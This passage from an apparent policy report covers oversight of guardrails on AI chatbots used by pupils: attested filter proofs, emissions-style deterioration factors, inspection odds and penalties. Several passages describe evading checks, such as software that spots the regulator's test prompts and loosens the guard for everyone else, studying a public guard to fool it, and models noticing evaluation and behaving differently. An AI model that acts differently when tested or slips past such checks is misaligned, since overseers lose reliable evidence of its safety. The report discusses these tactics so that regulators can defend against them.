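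These are children's conversations, and some will mention illness, family trouble or self-harm. In Europe, the firm needs a legal ground under the GDPR for reading them, must tell pupils that it reads them, and may keep no more than it needs. The European Union's recital on sexual deepfakes similarly suggests that a provider that controls its system through a website could track and report misuse, but only in full compliance with privacy law. Removing names may not be enough to make pupils anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite a warning from work on AI agents that timestamps and activity details can help identify a user. The firm could delete each sample after a month and keep only the reader's verdicts.

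Pupils and parents can also report bad replies. Workshop participants expected people to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. A permanent "report this reply" button suits people who respond only when unhappy, and the firm needs to hear from them.

Firms should report incidents to someone outside the firm. Existing databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria, according to research that Rao and colleagues cite, and participants were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour. A credit rule can give firms one address and a short form for recording what happened, which versions were running and whether the firm has fixed the problem. If thousands of products share a guard, the guard's developer should respond to a single report by testing the same wording and warning the other users.

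Finally, the approval should expire. No evidence supports any particular period, but a year is easy to remember and limits the damage if a firm misses a trigger.

### Proof that a filter ran

All these checks assume that the firm keeps honest records. A firm could switch off its guard and keep telling the regulator that the guard is running. Researchers have started building systems that would make such reports very hard to fake.

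Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that the rest of the machine can't interfere with. It works like this:

1. The firm loads a public program, containing the guard and its settings, into the sealed area.
2. The hardware calculates the program's hash.
3. The firm adds its private chatbot, whose replies have to pass through the program.
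4. For each reply, the hardware signs a statement containing the program's hash and a hash of the user's message and the reply.
5. Anyone with a copy of the public program can check the signature and the hashes.

The settings are part of the program, so a firm that raised its blocking threshold would change the hash. The researchers simulated tampering with the guard's code, the signed statement or the reply, and the check caught every attempt.

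With Llama Guard 3 as the filter, the sealed area increased the time to write and check a reply from roughly 2.5 seconds to 3.5. The computer with the sealed area cost $0.192 an hour, or about $1,700 a year. An ordinary computer that could run the same chatbot software cost $0.0104 an hour, or about $90 a year. The yearly difference is less than half the cost of one test with 2,000 replies.

A more serious problem is that the guard can run as proved and still miss unsafe text. In the same study, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe texts, and 41% of the texts it flagged were safe. The firm could have produced a valid proof for every unsafe text the guard missed. Jin and colleagues warn that nobody should advertise such a proof as proof of safety. They also point out that a dishonest developer can study the public guard, learn how to fool it, and then truthfully prove that it ran.

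The proof doesn't cover the system prompt either, because the firm adds its chatbot after the hardware calculates the hash. In these experiments, the guard also ran on an outside company's computers. The hardware could show that the program sent each text to that company, but users had to trust the company to run the right guard.

A related design proves which model is running. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes running an auditor's test on a model inside a sealed area of the hardware, which then signs the score. The test stays hidden from the model's owner, and the auditor never sees the weights. Later, each user can get a signed statement that a reply came from the model that earned that score. This would keep a hidden prompt set secret and catch a firm that deployed the wrong version, whether by accident or on purpose.

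The prototype is far too slow for a product. It generated 1.84 tokens a second on ordinary processors, so a 300-token answer would take nearly three minutes. At $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, the tutoring firm's replies would cost about $42,000 a year, compared with under $900 on a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues think newer chips with built-in sealed areas could cut the overhead to about five times the normal cost. Users would still have to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have found several ways to attack such hardware.

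Cryptographers are trying to remove that need for trust. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that it ran a particular model without revealing the weights. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model's calculation one layer at a time and links the proofs, which total about 83 kilobytes for a 12-layer model. But even GPT-2, a tiny model from 2019, needs more than 100 million multiplications per run. Schnabl and colleagues describe proofs of this general kind as orders of magnitude slower than their own method.

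A regulator shouldn't yet require these proofs from a twelve-person firm. It could accept them in place of some inspections, which would give hosting companies a reason to offer a sealed guard as a standard service.

### How car rules deal with ageing

Car regulators have dealt with the same problem for decades. A new car that passes an emissions test may pollute much more after 100,000 miles. The US government's *General Compliance Provisions for Control of Air Pollution* apply most emission limits throughout a car's "useful life", which for ordinary cars is 10 years or 120,000 miles, whichever comes first.

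The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can't wait ten years before approving a model, so the manufacturer has to predict how emissions will change as the car ages. For fuel vapour, one option is to drive a test car for its full useful life and measure its emissions at five or more points. The manufacturer then fits a line to the results and subtracts the level at about 4,000 miles from the level at the end of the line to get a deterioration factor. If emissions rose from 0.20 to 0.26 grams, the factor would be 0.06, and the manufacturer would add it to the results of similar new cars before comparing them with the limit. If the line slopes downwards, the factor is zero, so the manufacturer gets no credit for a car that seems to become cleaner with age.

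This is expensive for a company that sells few cars, so small-volume manufacturers may instead use deterioration factors assigned by the EPA. The current limit for this option is 5,000 vehicles a year, according to Counsel Stack, a legal database. The agency bases the factors on manufacturers' past ageing tests and sets them at the 70th percentile, so about 70% of the tested vehicles deteriorated by that much or less. It publishes them in letters such as *Assigned Deterioration Factors* (2005). A small manufacturer saves the cost of the test but usually has to assume more deterioration than its cars will show.

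An AI regulator could similarly measure an approved guard in, say, 40 products at approval and again a year later. If the 70th-percentile drop in the catch rate were 8 points, a small firm whose guard caught 92% of harmful examples would count as catching 84%. A firm that believed its protection lasted better could pay for repeated tests to show it. This approach would be fairer to small firms than requiring each to run a year-long study, and it would give the guard's developer a reason to publish updates that slow the decline.

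Nobody has collected the data to set such a factor. The comparison is also imperfect, since exhaust parts mostly wear out gradually, while a guard can lose much of its effect in one evening if a trick for getting around it spreads online. An assigned factor could account for gradual decline but not sudden failures.

To check the predictions, car regulators require manufacturers to test a specified number of cars that customers have been driving. If the results show that a manufacturer's ageing procedure doesn't predict real emissions, the EPA can withdraw approval of the procedure for future models, with at least 60 days' notice. One remedy is to raise the manufacturer's future factors by the average gap between predicted and real emissions.

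Two other parts of the eCFR text would be easy to apply to chatbots. Manufacturers must identify the software that controls emissions and notify the EPA of changes during production, including the reason and the expected effect. Cars must also detect faults in their own emission controls, store a code and alert the driver. A chatbot's software could alert the firm when the guard stops responding, and send pupils a short apology instead of an unchecked reply.

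### Volkswagen and controls that work only under test

Despite these rules, Volkswagen evaded the American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years, according to The Regulatory Review. Software in its diesel cars recognised laboratory tests from signals such as the steering wheel's position and the car's speed, and ran the emission controls fully only during those tests. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Researchers at West Virginia University helped to expose the fraud by measuring exhaust during normal driving.

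Such software was already illegal. The rules define a defeat device as one that "reduces the effectiveness of the emission control system" in conditions drivers can reasonably expect to meet, with exceptions such as protecting the vehicle from damage. Manufacturers must list every device that adjusts the emission controls and explain why it isn't a defeat device. Volkswagen didn't disclose this software, so the value of a disclosure rule depends on whether the regulator can find what a firm left off the list.

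A chatbot firm could build the equivalent with a few lines of code. If the regulator's prompts always came in one batch on a weekday morning from a known account, the software could apply a strict threshold to that account and a loose one to everyone else.

Protection could also lapse without anyone cheating. A test at a quiet hour would never reveal a setting that skips the guard when the guard is slow, so firms should have to declare any condition under which a safeguard weakens. Rao and colleagues add that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use.

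The best defence is to test the system in live use, as the researchers did on the road. A regulator can buy ordinary subscriptions, send its hidden prompts during the evening rush, and word them as a fourteen-year-old would. It can also compare the guard's results in the official test and in live use. If the guard blocked 90 of 100 harmful examples in the test but nothing in a month of 200,000 real drafts, something is wrong.

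### How many inspections, and how large a penalty

Suppose 5% of 2,000 approved firms have switched off their filters. Each randomly chosen firm has a 95% chance of being compliant, so the chance that 59 inspections find no violator is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, and the regulator has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% of firms were violating, it would need 299 inspections for the same chance.

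On average, though, the 59 inspections would find only 3 of the 100 violators, because each firm has a 3% chance of a visit.

A firm that cares only about money complies if the expected penalty exceeds what it would save by breaking the rule. Suppose switching off the filter saves a firm $6,000 a year, mostly in testing and staff time spent on complaints. If inspectors visit 10% of firms a year and always notice a missing filter, the penalty must exceed $60,000.

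| Yearly chance of getting caught | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 3% | $200,000 |
| 10% | $60,000 |
| 25% | $24,000 |
| 95% | $6,300 |

If inspectors notice only half of the missing filters, a firm with a 10% chance of a visit has only a 5% chance of getting caught, and the penalty has to double to $120,000. The calculation also assumes that the regulator fines a firm for one year's saving. A firm that cheats for five years before anyone visits has saved $30,000, so the penalty should grow with the length of the violation.

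The last row of the table shows why automatic reports are valuable. If the software reports within a day that a guard has stopped, the regulator learns of nearly every honest mistake and casual violation, and a modest fine is enough. Inspectors can then concentrate on firms that might falsify their reports. Falsification deserves a much larger penalty than switching off a filter, because it is deliberate and much harder to detect.

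### Firms that cannot pay

A company with only $20,000 can't pay a $60,000 penalty. The two people behind the companion app described earlier could close the company, leave the fine unpaid and start again under another name. If the most they can lose is $20,000, complying saves them money only if the chance of getting caught exceeds 30%, however large the fine is. Large fines can also frighten careful people into closing harmless services, as the announcements by British forum operators suggest.

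The regulator could instead suspend the product's credit, forcing the firm to take the product offline or meet the full duty. A month offline might hurt the tutoring firm more than the fine, but it would do a hobbyist little harm.

For products with many users or sensitive uses, the regulator could require insurance or a deposit before launch. A deposit ensures the money exists, but it also keeps out honest founders who don't have it. Insurance spreads the cost, though it improves behaviour only if the insurer can tell careful firms from careless ones and charge them differently. Automatic reports would also help insurers tell them apart.

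The cheapest answer for very small firms is probably to visit them more often, or at least to test their products remotely by sending a hidden set of prompts to each chatbot. At the earlier rate for reading replies, a set of 200 prompts costs about $400. Testing every high-exposure product this way once a year would raise the chance of catching a missing filter to nearly 100%, and a $20,000 penalty would then be more than enough to deter a firm that saves $6,000.

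### One year at the tutoring firm

The tutoring firm's approval starts in September, with the school year. The costs use two minutes a reply and $60 an hour, as before.

| When | What the firm does | Cost for the year |
|---|---|---|
| September | Records versions and settings, and runs the small test on 100 harmful and 100 borderline harmless examples | $640 |
| Every day | Passes 100 stored texts through the guard automatically | $7 |
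| Every month | Reads 50 real replies, half of them random and half just below the blocking threshold | $1,200 |
| December, March and June | Answers a hidden set of 200 prompts | $1,200 |
| July | Replaces the model during the holidays, adjusts the prompt and repeats the small test | $1,000 |
| August | Reviews the year's incidents and applies for renewal | $240 |

The total is about $4,300, almost exactly what the prompt and guard cost in their first year, which brings the combined cost to about $8,600. A fine-tuned adapter would need nearly the same checks, and the firm would have to train a new one in July.

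Suppose the daily check one morning in February shows the guard letting through 41 of the 50 harmful texts. The firm finds in the record that an employee raised the threshold the previous afternoon, after a parent complained about a blocked chemistry question. It restores the setting, reports the incident and reads the replies that went out overnight. In March, the guard scores 82 out of 100 on the hidden set, below the minimum of 84. Most of the misses involve a slang term for a drug that wasn't in use when the guard's developer trained it. The firm adds a rule for the term that day, tests it for false refusals, and sends the examples to the developer so that other schools' chatbots can block the term too.
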